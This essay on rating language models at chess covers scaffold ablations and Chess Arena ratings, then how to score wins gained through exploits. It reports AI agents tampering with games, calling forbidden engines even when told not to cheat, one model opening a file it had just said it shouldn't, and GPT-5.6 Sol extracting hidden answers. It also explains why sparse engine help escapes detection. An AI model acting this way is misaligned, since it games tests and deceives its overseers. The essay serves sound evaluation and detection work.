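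The comparison with human champions is uncertain because chess engines mostly play other engines, and their ratings needn't match human ones. Tom's Hardware puts Garry Kasparov at about 2800 in his prime and concludes that the old computer would beat him nine times out of ten. That follows from Elo's formula if the computer is rated 3200 on the same scale. The two articles also give different ratings for current Stockfish, about 3300 in one and about 3700 in the other. Hackaday concludes more cautiously that the computer would probably have won at least a few games against Kasparov or Deep Blue.

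The project does measure programming. Crafty gained about 600 points at ten seconds a move, which is a real engineering achievement, and games against the original version test it clearly. Stockfish had most of its strength before Claude optimised anything. The adapted version already played at 3000 with ten seconds a move, and the later changes added about 100 points at that speed and about 350 at one second a move.

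Carlini, who chose the engines and the computer and directed the work, also deserves part of the credit for these gains. Claude probably didn't have to invent the features it added to Crafty, since Stockfish's source code is public and programmers have discussed such techniques for decades. We could measure Claude's contribution by having it improve Crafty without human direction, or write an engine from scratch, and comparing the results with a human programmer's work on the same task.

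The finished engines don't call Claude during a game. They would play equally well if Anthropic switched it off.

### How to attribute a score

The ablations suggest a general method. An evaluator first rates the model with the plainest scaffold, then adds each component separately and rates the model again with the same thinking effort, opponents and openings. The last test uses all the components together.

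Adding the board to the prompt and adding the legal moves seem to have helped o4-mini more or less independently, although 30 games per setup are too few to be sure. The board alone added 104 rating points and the legal moves alone added 283, for a sum of 387, while adding both raised the rating by 409. In percentage points, the separate gains were 10 and 20, and the combined gain was only 23, but a score that is already 93% has little room to rise.

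Measuring a small effect takes many games. The difference between two ratings from 100 games each has a margin of error of about ±100 points. To detect a 50-point gain from a notes file, an evaluator would need about 400 games with the file and 400 without it.

The other half of the method is to keep the scaffold and replace the model with something weak. Suppose a scaffold shows the model an engine's three best moves and asks it to choose. These ratings are invented, but they show what to look for:

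| Who chooses the move | Plain scaffold | Engine's three best moves shown |
|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | 400 | 2600 |
| Language model | 1600 | 2700 |

The model's choices add 1,200 points in the plain scaffold, but only 100 when the engine has already removed the bad moves. Without the random chooser's result, a reader might take the 2700 as evidence that the model is very strong. A *ChessArena* rating can also overstate playing strength, since the random mover reached 1524 there, mostly through forfeits.

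Kolasani and colleagues came close to running this control with groups of models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 41.9% against the random mover, and 73.6% of its games reached a natural end. The researchers then had Gemini and two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini propose replies, and GPT-4.1 wrote the final one. This group scored 78.9% and finished every game. GPT-4.1 alone scored 43.8%, so neither of the two main models accounts for the group's score on its own.

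A group made up entirely of weaker models, such as copies of GPT-4.1 Mini, still finished every game but won none. This suggests that the group arrangement prevented the format failures and that Gemini supplied the winning moves. The control is imperfect because the model writing the final replies also changed.

The choice of that final model also mattered. When it was o4-mini at low effort, it commented on the quality of the proposals instead of giving a command. The scaffold may be partly responsible, because the model's instructions came from a general-purpose system and called for a refined, comprehensive answer in British spelling.

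A group of models also writes more text than one model does. To tell whether the arrangement or the extra text helps, an evaluator should give a single model the same total number of tokens. If a program does the playing, the evaluator should also run it without the model, and if the rating stays the same, the model added nothing during the games.

### Rating the model and its setup together

Chess Arena, an open server unrelated to the *ChessArena* benchmark, rates each combination of model, settings and harness (its name for the scaffold) as a separate player. The same model at two thinking efforts, or in two coding tools, counts as two players.

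Anyone can connect an AI agent to the server. The agent receives a drawing of the board, a list of the pieces and the legal moves, and sends back a move. It plays other people's agents, or Stockfish if none is waiting. The server never pairs two agents registered under the same nickname, which makes it harder for someone to raise one agent's rating by having another lose to it. The ratings use Glicko-2 on an arbitrary scale, with a player that moves at random fixed at 400 and three levels of Stockfish fixed at 800, 1400 and 2000.

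In early September 2026, the arena had too few games for a meaningful ranking. Claude Opus 5 was first with a rating of 1779 after two wins, but its rating deviation of 242 gives an interval nearly 1,000 points wide. Each of the seven models had played in only one harness. All four Claude models used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the other three used different harnesses. If Claude models score higher, their lead could therefore come from the harness. The arena can separate the model's effect from the harness's only once people enter the same model in several harnesses.

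The arena reports forfeits and move quality separately from its combined rating, and these extra statistics are already useful. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had no blunders and the lowest average loss per move of any model, but it forfeited its only game. It averaged 145 seconds a move and overran the soft deadline on about a quarter of its moves. One game is little evidence of how well it plays, but it seems to have lost because it was slow, which a combined rating alone can't show.

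Rating every combination of model, scaffold and thinking effort separately takes many games. Ten models in four scaffolds at three thinking efforts make 120 players, which would need 12,000 games against anchors at 100 games each. The FEN results for Grok and o4-mini show that a scaffold can affect different models very differently, so an evaluator can't safely save games by assuming that it adds the same number of points to each. Testing fewer scaffolds properly, including one plain scaffold that every model uses, is probably better. The arena has a reference harness for this purpose, and its headline table counts only games played through that harness.

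Even when the harness is named, we can't tell everything an agent did. Claude Code can run programs on its user's computer, and the arena's server receives only the chosen move, so the move could have come from an engine. Opus 5 blundered on 13% of its moves, so it is very unlikely that it copied a strong engine throughout its two wins, but engine use would be harder to rule out if its record were stronger.

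## What has been measured when a model wins by interfering with the game?

An agent that copies an engine's moves still wins or loses on the board, but if it has a command line, it may also be able to access the software that runs the game. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports on an experiment in which some reasoning models that had command-line access and were told to beat a strong chess engine interfered with the game instead of outplaying the engine.

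An exploit is a win obtained by acting on the software instead of by making moves on the board. It isn't evidence of raw playing strength, because the model's moves didn't produce the result. It might show that the model will break rules to reach a goal, or only that the task was badly worded.

### A game or a puzzle?

Palisade Research, the non-profit that ran the experiment, described it as cheating and hacking in *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising post from December 2025. In the comments on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected to both words. The argument had five premises:

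1. The prompt told the models to win, not to play.
2. The models had full access to the computer, and the prompt told them to look around before starting. They didn't have to get past any security.
3. The prompt didn't mention a tournament or a measurement of chess strength that interference would spoil.
4. Altering a chess game isn't wrong in itself. A programmer might do it to see how Stockfish behaves when it's losing.
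5. A model that can't beat a strong engine by playing could therefore reasonably conclude that it faced a puzzle, with some solution other than good chess.

On this view, the result mainly shows that the instruction was ambiguous. The critic compared the models to landscapers told to clear away a mess of branches. If they also demolish a white gazebo, something is wrong with the landscapers, but if they clear away an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, the customer gave bad instructions.

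One reply was that chess has well-known rules, and the models know them. The critic answered that the rules are the same whether someone is playing a game or solving a puzzle that involves chess, so a model can't use them to tell which of the two it has been given. That seems right, but most requests involving chess are requests to play by the rules, and a model could take that as the default.

Palisade's side also pointed out that most models did not interfere in the default setup. If the prompt naturally read as a puzzle, more of them should have. This is only moderate evidence, because a model may have played normally without noticing that it could interfere. Another commenter added that one model still interfered under milder versions of the prompt, including one that didn't tell it to look around. So premise 2 can't explain all of the interference.

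The third reply concerned the term specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal goal in a way its author didn't intend, with or without malice. In the standard example, a program learned to steer a boat in a racing game and went round in circles collecting power-ups, because those earned points, without ever finishing the race. The critic accepted that malice wasn't essential, but argued that anyone can produce endless examples of specification gaming by writing bad instructions, and that most of them would tell us little about the model.

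The critic conceded that the prompt didn't clearly permit interference, and never claimed that the models were unaware of what cheating is. A Palisade researcher conceded in turn that the experiment was somewhat ambiguous and that the general-purpose command-line instructions made the situation less clear. He also agreed that altering a game would be fine in the critic's examples, though he thought such cases uncommon. Palisade Research concedes in its own post that experiments on model behaviour mostly produce existence proofs, which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but don't explain when or why it does.

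That leaves a disagreement about how clear the task was, which experiments can test.

### Experiments that could settle it

An evaluator could keep the computer, the engine and the model the same and change one thing at a time in the prompt. The two explanations predict different results:

| Change | If the wording was to blame | If the model goes for the win regardless |
|---|---|---|
| "Win" becomes "play" | Interference nearly disappears | It falls only a little |
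| The prompt says the test measures skill at chess under the normal rules | Interference nearly disappears | It falls only a little |
| The prompt forbids interference | Interference stops | Some remains |
| Other copies of the model say how they read the task | They think interference is allowed | They think it's forbidden, but the model does it anyway |

Forbidding interference is the least decisive of these tests if the model then stops interfering. The critic could say the ban removed the ambiguity, and Palisade could say the model obeys explicit bans but ignores rules that people usually leave unstated. Changing the verb or stating the purpose is a better test because it clarifies the task without warning the model that someone is checking.

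Asking models how they interpret the task also has limits, since a leading question could produce either answer. The question would have to be neutral, and the copies of the model that answer it shouldn't be the ones that play.

A model's stated view may not match its actions either. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, describes a protein-design task in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted designs, then opened the file in its next command. Ambiguous wording is a poor explanation in a case like this, because the model had just written down the correct reading.

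### One changed sentence

The closest thing to the deciding experiment is also in *CheatBench*, where Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test by Goodhart Labs. An agent plays an unnamed opponent, actually Stockfish, on a computer where it can also reach a chess engine. They counted an agent as cheating if it asked that engine for a move during the game. Asking for a move is unauthorised help rather than interference with the game, but it raises the same question of what the instructions allow.

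Both versions of the prompt began by telling the agent that the test was about its ability to play chess. The original then said the aim was to measure its "ability to beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". The new version said the aim was to measure its "chess ability with other players". Each model played 20 games with each prompt:

| Model | Used the engine, original prompt | Used the engine, new prompt |
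|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30% | 0% |

Luck can't plausibly explain Astra's drop from 18 games to 3. Fable's drop from 6 to 0 would happen by chance about 2% of the time. With only 20 games, though, Fable's true rate under the new prompt could still be above 10%.

The result supports the critic on the main point, since one sentence made most of the difference. Phan and colleagues explain it much as the critic would. They say no agent can beat a best-in-class engine by its own play, so the original prompt set an impossible task and left unclear what the agent was supposed to do.

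But the original prompt did say that this was a test of chess ability, and according to premise 3, Palisade's experiment lacked that kind of context. Astra still used the engine in 18 of 20 games. It also used the engine in three games under the new prompt, where it had no impossible goal as an excuse.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the word "beat", because the new sentence also removed the reference to top engines. Two more prompts would separate these effects, one about playing against the best engines and one about beating other players. If the engine use comes from the impossible goal, it should drop when the opponents are beatable, even if the prompt still says "beat".

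Evidence from outside chess is less favourable to the critic. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that raised the score without doing the intended work. The agents took the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and prompts that drew attention to whether a result was valid lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Clearer wording evidently helps much more in some tasks than in others.

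### Chess skill, finding an exploit and using it

To win through an exploit, a model has to find it and be willing to use it, and neither requires being good at chess. Suppose one model finds an exploit in 90% of its games and uses it in 10% of those, while another finds one in 10% of its games and uses it in 90% of those. Both use an exploit in 9% of their games, but the second is far more willing to, and would become a much bigger problem if it got better at exploring computers.

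Phan and colleagues recorded whether models found planted clues separately from whether they used them. On four kinds of task, none of them chess, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three newer models did, and also acted on fewer of the clues they found. So at least part of the older models' good behaviour came from not noticing the opportunity. This might also explain why some models in Palisade's experiment played normally, but these results don't show that it does.

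*CheatBench* also has its own board-game tasks, in which an agent has to win a game of chess or Go against another model, starting from a favourable position. An honest win is therefore possible. A configuration file reveals how to reach an engine, and the agent counts as cheating if it calls it. These are the rates for chess and Go together:

| Agent | Games with an attempt to use the engine |
|---|---|
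| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |

Not every model uses the engine when told to win. The differences between models may reflect willingness to cheat, but a zero could also mean that the agent never found the file. DeepSeek's zero doesn't show a general reluctance to cheat, since the model cheated in every episode of several other categories, including the creative writing and drawing tasks.

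Explicit reminders worked for some of these models. When the chess prompt also told the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, Astra and Fable never used the engine, but Muse Spark used it in 27% of games and Gemini in 73%. When the reminder was "Don't cheat!" instead, Muse Spark used it in 20% and Gemini in 87%. Judging by the percentages, each model probably played about 15 games with each reminder, so the difference between the two reminders could easily be chance. But ambiguity is unlikely to explain Gemini's behaviour when the prompt tells it not to cheat.

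The rate also depends on the scaffold. Astra's rate on the board games was 25% in OpenAI's coding tool and 57.5% in a general-purpose one, while Kimi's fell from 30.6% to 13.9%.

An evaluator could measure chess strength, the ability to find exploits, and the willingness to use them separately. The evaluator could first rate the model's chess where no exploit is available, then give it permission to look for weaknesses in the software and count how many it finds. To test willingness, the evaluator could tell every model about the same exploit, without saying whether to use it, and see which ones do. Differences in how well the models explore would then not affect the result.

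### Which games count as exploits?

Evaluators have to identify exploits before they can decide how to score them. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, has a usable rule. It counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and its purpose is clear from the commands themselves. The agent's written reasoning can support the finding but isn't required, because some models reveal much more of it than others. Attempts that the agent later undid or that the software blocked still count, and ambiguous specification gaming is recorded separately.

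In chess, this would mean that trying to change the result is an exploit attempt, but looking through a folder is not. If the critic is right about Palisade's prompt, those games should be recorded as ambiguous. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids some of this judgement by building known exploits into text-based games, so that a program can detect with certainty when an agent uses one.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) is interested in something different, namely how far exploits distort a score. It defines the distortion as

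`G = S_exploit − S_intended`

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. A suspicious action that doesn't affect the score doesn't count as distortion.

If a model tries to interfere, fails, and then loses the game normally, *OWE-Bench*'s rule counts the attempt because it is evidence of willingness to interfere. But G is zero, and there's no reason to leave the game out of the rating.

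### Three ratings from the same 100 games

Say a model plays 100 games against an engine rated 2000. It wins 20 through exploits and scores 16 points in the other 80. The rating formula gives three answers, depending on what the evaluator does with the 20:

| Exploits count as | Points / games | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 36 / 100 | 36% | 1900 |
| Nothing (discarded) | 16 / 80 | 20% | 1759 |
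| Losses | 16 / 100 | 16% | 1712 |

The highest and lowest ratings are 188 points apart, although the model made the same moves. Each rating has a margin of error from luck of 70 to 95 points either way. Playing more games would shrink that margin, but not the 188-point gap.

Counting exploits as wins makes the rating almost meaningless, because an exploit may work equally well against any opponent. A model that wins a fifth of its games through exploits and loses the rest would be rated 1759 if it played this engine, but 3259, far above any human, if it played an engine rated 3500.

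The model's raw playing strength depends on what it would have scored in those 20 games without the exploits. That score could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points, so, apart from luck, the model's true rating lies between the ratings in the top and bottom rows. If it would have scored at the same rate as in the other 80 games, it would have earned 4 more points, for 20 out of 100, and discarding the 20 games gives the correct rating of 1759. If it would have lost all 20, the correct rating is 1712.

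### Why discarding games can flatter a model

Discarding the games in which a model interfered is fair only if those games were otherwise typical. A model that is winning has little reason to interfere, so most interference may happen in lost positions. In that case, discarding these games mostly removes ones the model would probably have lost, which overstates its strength.

The bias can be very large. Playing honestly, a model might win 12 games out of 100, draw 16 and lose 72, which gives it 20 points and a rating of 1759. If it instead interferes whenever it's about to lose, discarding those games removes all 72 losses and leaves 20 points from 28 games, a score of 71%. The model's rating rises by 400 to 2159, even though the evaluator gave it no credit for the games it interfered with.

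Counting exploits as losses removes this incentive and is easy to apply. But it rates a model too low if the model interferes in level or winning positions, or before the first move. The rating then reflects conduct as well as strength, much as a strict forfeit rule makes it reflect the legality of moves. A model that interfered in all 100 games would score zero and have no finite rating, even if it could play chess very well.

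A better solution is to close off the exploit and have the model play on from the last position before the interference. If it interfered before the first move, the evaluator replays the whole game. The replays supply the missing scores, so the evaluator can calculate S_intended directly. If the model lost all 20 replays, the exploits had added 20 percentage points to its score, or 188 points to its rating. If replays are impossible, the evaluator should report the number of exploits and the ratings at both limits.

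### METR's three time horizons

The choice between these rules had a much larger effect in an evaluation outside chess. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

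| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates are in the same order as in the chess example, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. One reason is that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so a few results can greatly change the estimate of a long time horizon.

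Discarding runs with interference also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. Similarly, if a model interfered with chess games only against the strongest engines, discarding those games would leave only uninformative ones against weak opponents.

The scoring rule also affects how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Sol's ranking is uncertain even at 11.3 hours, because Mythos Preview's result was at least 16 hours and Sol's interval extends to 40 hours.

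METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI provided those benchmark scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Like the two sides in the chess debate, METR thinks the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

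## How can an evaluator tell that a model had no help?

Clearer instructions made some models use an engine less often, but a test of raw playing strength requires that they never use one. The evaluator can forbid tools or remove them.

If a model has a command line and only the prompt forbids engines, its score depends partly on whether it follows that instruction. Suppose two models play at 1600 without help, but one uses an engine to win a tenth of its games. Against an opponent rated 2000, that model would score 18% instead of 9% and be rated 1739, so the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it was better at chess.

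An evaluator can remove the tools by giving the model a text-only interface. The evaluator's computer stores the board, checks the moves and runs the opponent, and the model only receives and sends text. If the model replies with a Python program, nothing runs it. The model also can't tamper with the game, because it has no access to the evaluator's computer. This setup makes it much easier to trust the no-tools rules used by Kaggle and by the 1900-rated player on Manifold.

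The scaffold can still help the model, for example by listing legal moves in an engine's order of preference, a risk that the commenter on Hackaday raised. An evaluator can test for this with a dummy player that always takes the first move on the list. If it plays much better than a player that moves at random, the order of the list contains information about which moves are good.

Tests of coding agents have to give the model a computer. Removing Stockfish and network access from that computer prevents the easiest kinds of help, but the model can still write a small chess engine, so the evaluator needs a log of every command the model runs.

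Evaluators have less control in an open competition. On Chess Arena, players type in the names of the model and the harness themselves, so someone could register Stockfish under the name of a Claude model.

### What happens on the company's servers

Even with a text-only interface, the evaluator of a closed model sees only the text sent to the company and the text that comes back, so the model could get help in between without the evaluator knowing.

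Consumer chat products are the hardest to check because they may search the web or run code without showing it. They also hide settings, so testers don't know which ones they are using. *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher's 2023 study, points out that users of the ChatGPT website couldn't set the maximum reply length or the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token.

An evaluator who uses the programming interface that companies sell to developers (the API) can usually choose the settings and send a request that offers the model no tools. But the evaluator must still trust the company that nothing else ran. Companies may also hide a reasoning model's working or show only a summary, so the evaluator can't search the full text for an engine's output. Token counts help a little. A reasoning model that solves a hard position in ten tokens looks suspicious, but that doesn't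 prove it had help, because some models play decently with almost no working.

A company can also change the model it offers under the same name. In 2023 some users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse. *Debunking the Chessboard* calls the evidence weak and adds that OpenAI's lack of transparency didn't help. An evaluator should use a dated version of the model where the company offers one, and send it the same few hundred positions before and after the games. If many more answers differ between these two runs than between two runs on the same day, the model or its settings have probably changed.

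Open models leave little doubt about outside help, because anyone can download the weights and run them on a computer with no network connection and no chess software.

### Did gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct have a hidden engine?

When people found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played like a good club player, many suspected that OpenAI's system recognised chess notation and passed the game to an engine. Outsiders couldn't inspect the servers, but they could test whether the model behaved like an engine. An engine makes no illegal moves. It chooses a move from the position, so it should play equally well however the game record is written. It should also play well in absurd positions, because it calculates instead of relying on what usually happens in games.

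Carlini saw no illegal moves in a few thousand, as the engine theory predicts. *Debunking the Chessboard* has a larger sample, 439 games against Stockfish, and 70 of them (16%) contained output that wasn't a legal move. That is only 0.3% of the 23,066 moves, and most of the 70 were not attempts to move a piece at all:

- In 53 games the model wrote `1-0`, or just `1-`, which is how a game record shows that White has won. It nearly always did this as Black. Acher checked 48 of these positions and found that White had a forced mate in 19 and a large advantage in 25, so the model was in effect resigning.
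- In six games it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, as in `gxh8=`.
- In five it began a comment, once with `{[%clk`, the start of a clock reading in online game records.
- In the remaining six it gave an impossible move. (Acher's commentary counts eight.) Some of these moved a pinned piece, which would have exposed the king to check, and others jumped over a piece in the way.

An engine doesn't start writing comments or jump its queen over a pawn. A program that continues game records might well do both.

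Evidence from the game record also suggests that the model had no engine. Carlini's model solved only about half as many puzzles when an absurd move history led to the same position. When Acher changed the header from a world championship match to an ordinary tournament with lower-rated players, the model's rating rose only from 1742 to 1752, which could happen with or without an engine.

Changing the temperature is a more revealing test. When Acher raised it from 0 to 0.8, the rating fell from 1742 to 1519. His counts also suggest that illegal output became more common, appearing in 29 of about 101 games at the higher temperature and 41 of about 338 at zero, though he thought the effect was slight. A hidden engine's choice of move shouldn't depend on the temperature of the model that copies it out. Copying errors can't easily explain the drop, since a miscopied move would often be illegal,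 and the rating fell by 216 points even in games with only legal moves.

The results in absurd positions are mixed. The model copied a joke opening. It missed what Carlini calls an obvious pawn push in one puzzle but solved another rated 2600. In Acher's 73 games that began with ten random moves, it made an illegal move in only two. Both an engine and a language model that keeps track of the board would make few illegal moves in such games. Acher couldn't judge how well the model played in them, because the random moves usually left one side far ahead.

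This evidence makes it very unlikely that an engine chose every move. OpenAI would have had to weaken the engine deliberately, since the model scored only 32% against reduced versions of Stockfish, and the engine would also have had to resign, write comments and play worse after a silly opening. Karvonen's small chess network, which certainly had no engine, also played much worse after random openings. Training could also explain the model's skill. If OpenAI trained it on game records like those Willison pointed to in GPT-4's data, imitating them might plausibly produce a rating of about 1750.

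The tests can't exclude an engine that supplied only some of the moves. They also can't exclude a setup described by derefr, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, in which the model recognises chess notation and silently hands over to another language model trained mostly on chess, or switches on an adapter (a small set of extra weights trained for chess). Either would respond to the prompt and occasionally make an illegal move, as testers saw.

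derefr didn't actually believe this, and suggested that if OpenAI had built such a system, newer GPT models would probably show signs of it. The two versions would also mean different things for the rating. Moves from a separate chess model wouldn't measure gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's raw playing strength, while an adapter is arguably part of the model, like any other extra training.

These tests are less useful for current models. A weakness that no engine has is good evidence that a model played without one. But a strong reasoning model that reads the board correctly should play legally, ignore the header and cope with strange positions even without an engine, so doing these things is poor evidence that it used one.

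### Comparing a player's moves with an engine's

Chess officials have a similar problem with players who secretly consult engines. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan developed the best-known statistical method for catching them. It compares how often someone plays the engine's first choice with how often players with the same rating normally do (Regan, 2025, *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*). The expected share rises from 39% at a rating of 1400 to about 50% at 2100 and 61% at 2800.

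Suppose a model's claimed rating predicts 45% agreement, and it agrees with the engine on 120 of 200 moves, or 60%. If the moves are independent, the standard error is

`√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) = 0.035`

The result is 0.15 above expectation, which is about 4.3 standard errors (0.15/0.035), or a z-score of 4.3. Luck alone would produce a z-score this high about once in 100,000 tries. On Regan's chart, 45% corresponds to a rating of roughly 1780 and 60% to more than 2700.

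That still isn't enough for a verdict. Regan requires a z-score of at least 2.5 for statistics to support other evidence, and says they could justify a judgement alone at 5. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, a set of slides on the method, says 4.75 or 4.5 might be enough, but the example falls short of even 4.5.

The threshold is high partly because officials check so many people. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so a one-in-30,000 result should turn up about three times without any cheating. Similarly, an evaluator who screens 136 honest leaderboard entries should expect about one z-score above 2.5.

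The meaning of a high z-score also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that about one player in 10,000 cheats in person and about one in 50 online. If a z-score threshold of 4.3 caught every cheat, the odds that a flagged player had cheated would be about ten to one in person and 2,000 to one online. For a language model, the starting odds depend on the setup. Engine use is quite likely if the model has access to a command line and a chess engine, and much less likely if it has only a text interface.

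### Why the count can mislead

Some positions have only one sensible move, such as recapturing a queen, and almost anyone finds it. Suppose the expected 45% match with the engine is based on a fifth of positions being like this. The player would then match the engine in about 31% of the others. If two fifths of the positions in these games were obvious, the expected rate would be 59%, and the model's 60% would be ordinary.

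Regan therefore uses two stages. A quick screening test compares players with broad averages. By default it covers turns 9 to 60, which leaves out most of the memorised opening. In 2023 it gave a player rated in the 1400s a result five standard deviations above the norm, although that player scored only 4 points from 9 games. The full test takes hours per game and looks at the specific positions the player faced. According to *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, another set of slides, it assigns every legal move a probability based on the player's rating. In an easy position, the engine's move gets most of the probability, so finding it is little evidence of outside help.

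The engine's settings can also change the number of matching moves. *HOW TO CATCH A CHESS CHEATER* describes an early accusation by the chess manager Silvio Danailov, based on how often a player's moves matched those of the engine Fritz. Nobody could reproduce the figure properly, because it wasn't clear how long Fritz had searched each move or whether it was in a mode that searches several lines at once. An engine's top choice can change during a search, so an accuser who counts every move that was the top choice at some point will find too many matches.

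Moves in a game aren't independent either. A player who finds the right plan may match the engine four times in a row. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* compares this to insuring houses against floods. If the houses are close together, the expected number that flood stays the same, but very high and very low totals become more likely. If dependence made the 200 moves equivalent to only 100 independent ones, the z-score would fall from 4.3 to 3.0. Repeated games make this problem worse, since ten identical games of 20 moves contain only 20 different decisions.

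The biggest problem in applying Regan's method to language models is probably the lack of a baseline. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* explains that the method ties its skill settings to the ratings of people. A model playing without help might find the engine's move 60% of the time and still have a low rating because it gives away a queen every other game, so by human standards it would appear to be cheating.

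It isn't clear which rating an evaluator should start from. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, while the leaderboard anchored to the Maia engines gives it 1587 at best. Regan's chart would predict that a player matches the engine's choice on about 49% of moves at the higher rating and 42% at the lower. If Sol matched the engine on 52% of 200 moves, its z-score would be 0.7 using the higher rating and 2.9 using the lower. If a model had an engine's help in the games that earned its rating, the rating is too high, and engine-like moves will seem consistent with it.

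A better baseline is the same model playing without tools against the same opponents, from the same openings. This comparison is somewhat less precise because both rates are now uncertain. With 200 moves in each setup, a rise from 45% to 60% gives a z-score of only 3.0, but with 1,000 moves in each it gives 6.8.

### Help too small to see

An engine can also help so rarely that the agreement rate hardly changes. Taking a move from the engine raises that move's chance of a match from 45% to 100%. Over 200 moves, a model would have to take about a third of its moves from the engine to raise its average z-score to 5, and about a sixth to raise it to 2.5. A model that took every tenth move from an engine would usually go undetected.

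Much less help than that can win games. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had two copies of Stockfish play each other at a 1500 setting, with a much stronger Stockfish sometimes choosing a move for White. These are White's average scores, with the gain converted to rating points by Elo's formula:

| Help for White | Average score | Gain in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | – |
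| Five moves at random times | 0.585 | about 50 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 | about 140 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 | about 255 |

One borrowed move in a 40-move game raises the agreement rate by about 1.4 percentage points. An evaluator would need more than 800 games for the average z-score to reach 5. Keren's players were weakened engines, so the gains for a language model could be quite different. A model whose main weakness is the occasional blunder might gain more than they did.

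Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, try to detect selective help from the timing of good moves. An honest player usually makes more mistakes as positions get harder, while a player who consults an engine on the hard positions gets more accurate there. Both can play the same total number of moves that match the engine's choice. The test tracks difficulty and accuracy through the game and measures whether a rise in one tends to come before a rise in the other. In simulated games, it caught 98% of blatant assistance but almost none of the subtle kind.

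The test also lets an evaluator check after every game without accumulating false alarms. It keeps a running score. If play is honest, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%.

This check needs a new baseline before it is used on reasoning models. They often write far more when a position is hard, so a model with no help might also play unusually well in some hard positions.

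### What to publish

Because an outsider can't rule out every kind of help from the moves alone, a report should let other people repeat the test and examine the games. It should state:

- the exact model version, the company that served it and the dates of the games
- the thinking effort, temperature and token limit, along with the average number of tokens per move
- the full prompt as the model received it, including error messages and exact spacing
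- the scaffold code, including anything that repairs replies. Acher's program completed pawn promotions for GPT-4 but not for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which slightly favoured GPT-4.
- the tools available, and whether the evaluator removed the others or only forbade them
- the forfeit rule and the number of forfeits. Acher's rating for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is 1743 without the games that contained illegal output and 1696 with those games as losses.
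- the anchors, with each engine's version, settings, thinking time and hardware. Acher warns that Stockfish's strength under a one-second limit depends heavily on the computer.
- the number of games against each opponent with each colour, including any that the evaluator left out
- the moves of every game in PGN, and logs with the raw replies, times, token counts and tool calls. With these, a reader can recalculate the rating, rerun the engine comparison and catch simple slips. Acher's post, for example, gives its total as 878 games in one place and 858 in another, and the counts for the separate models add up to 878.
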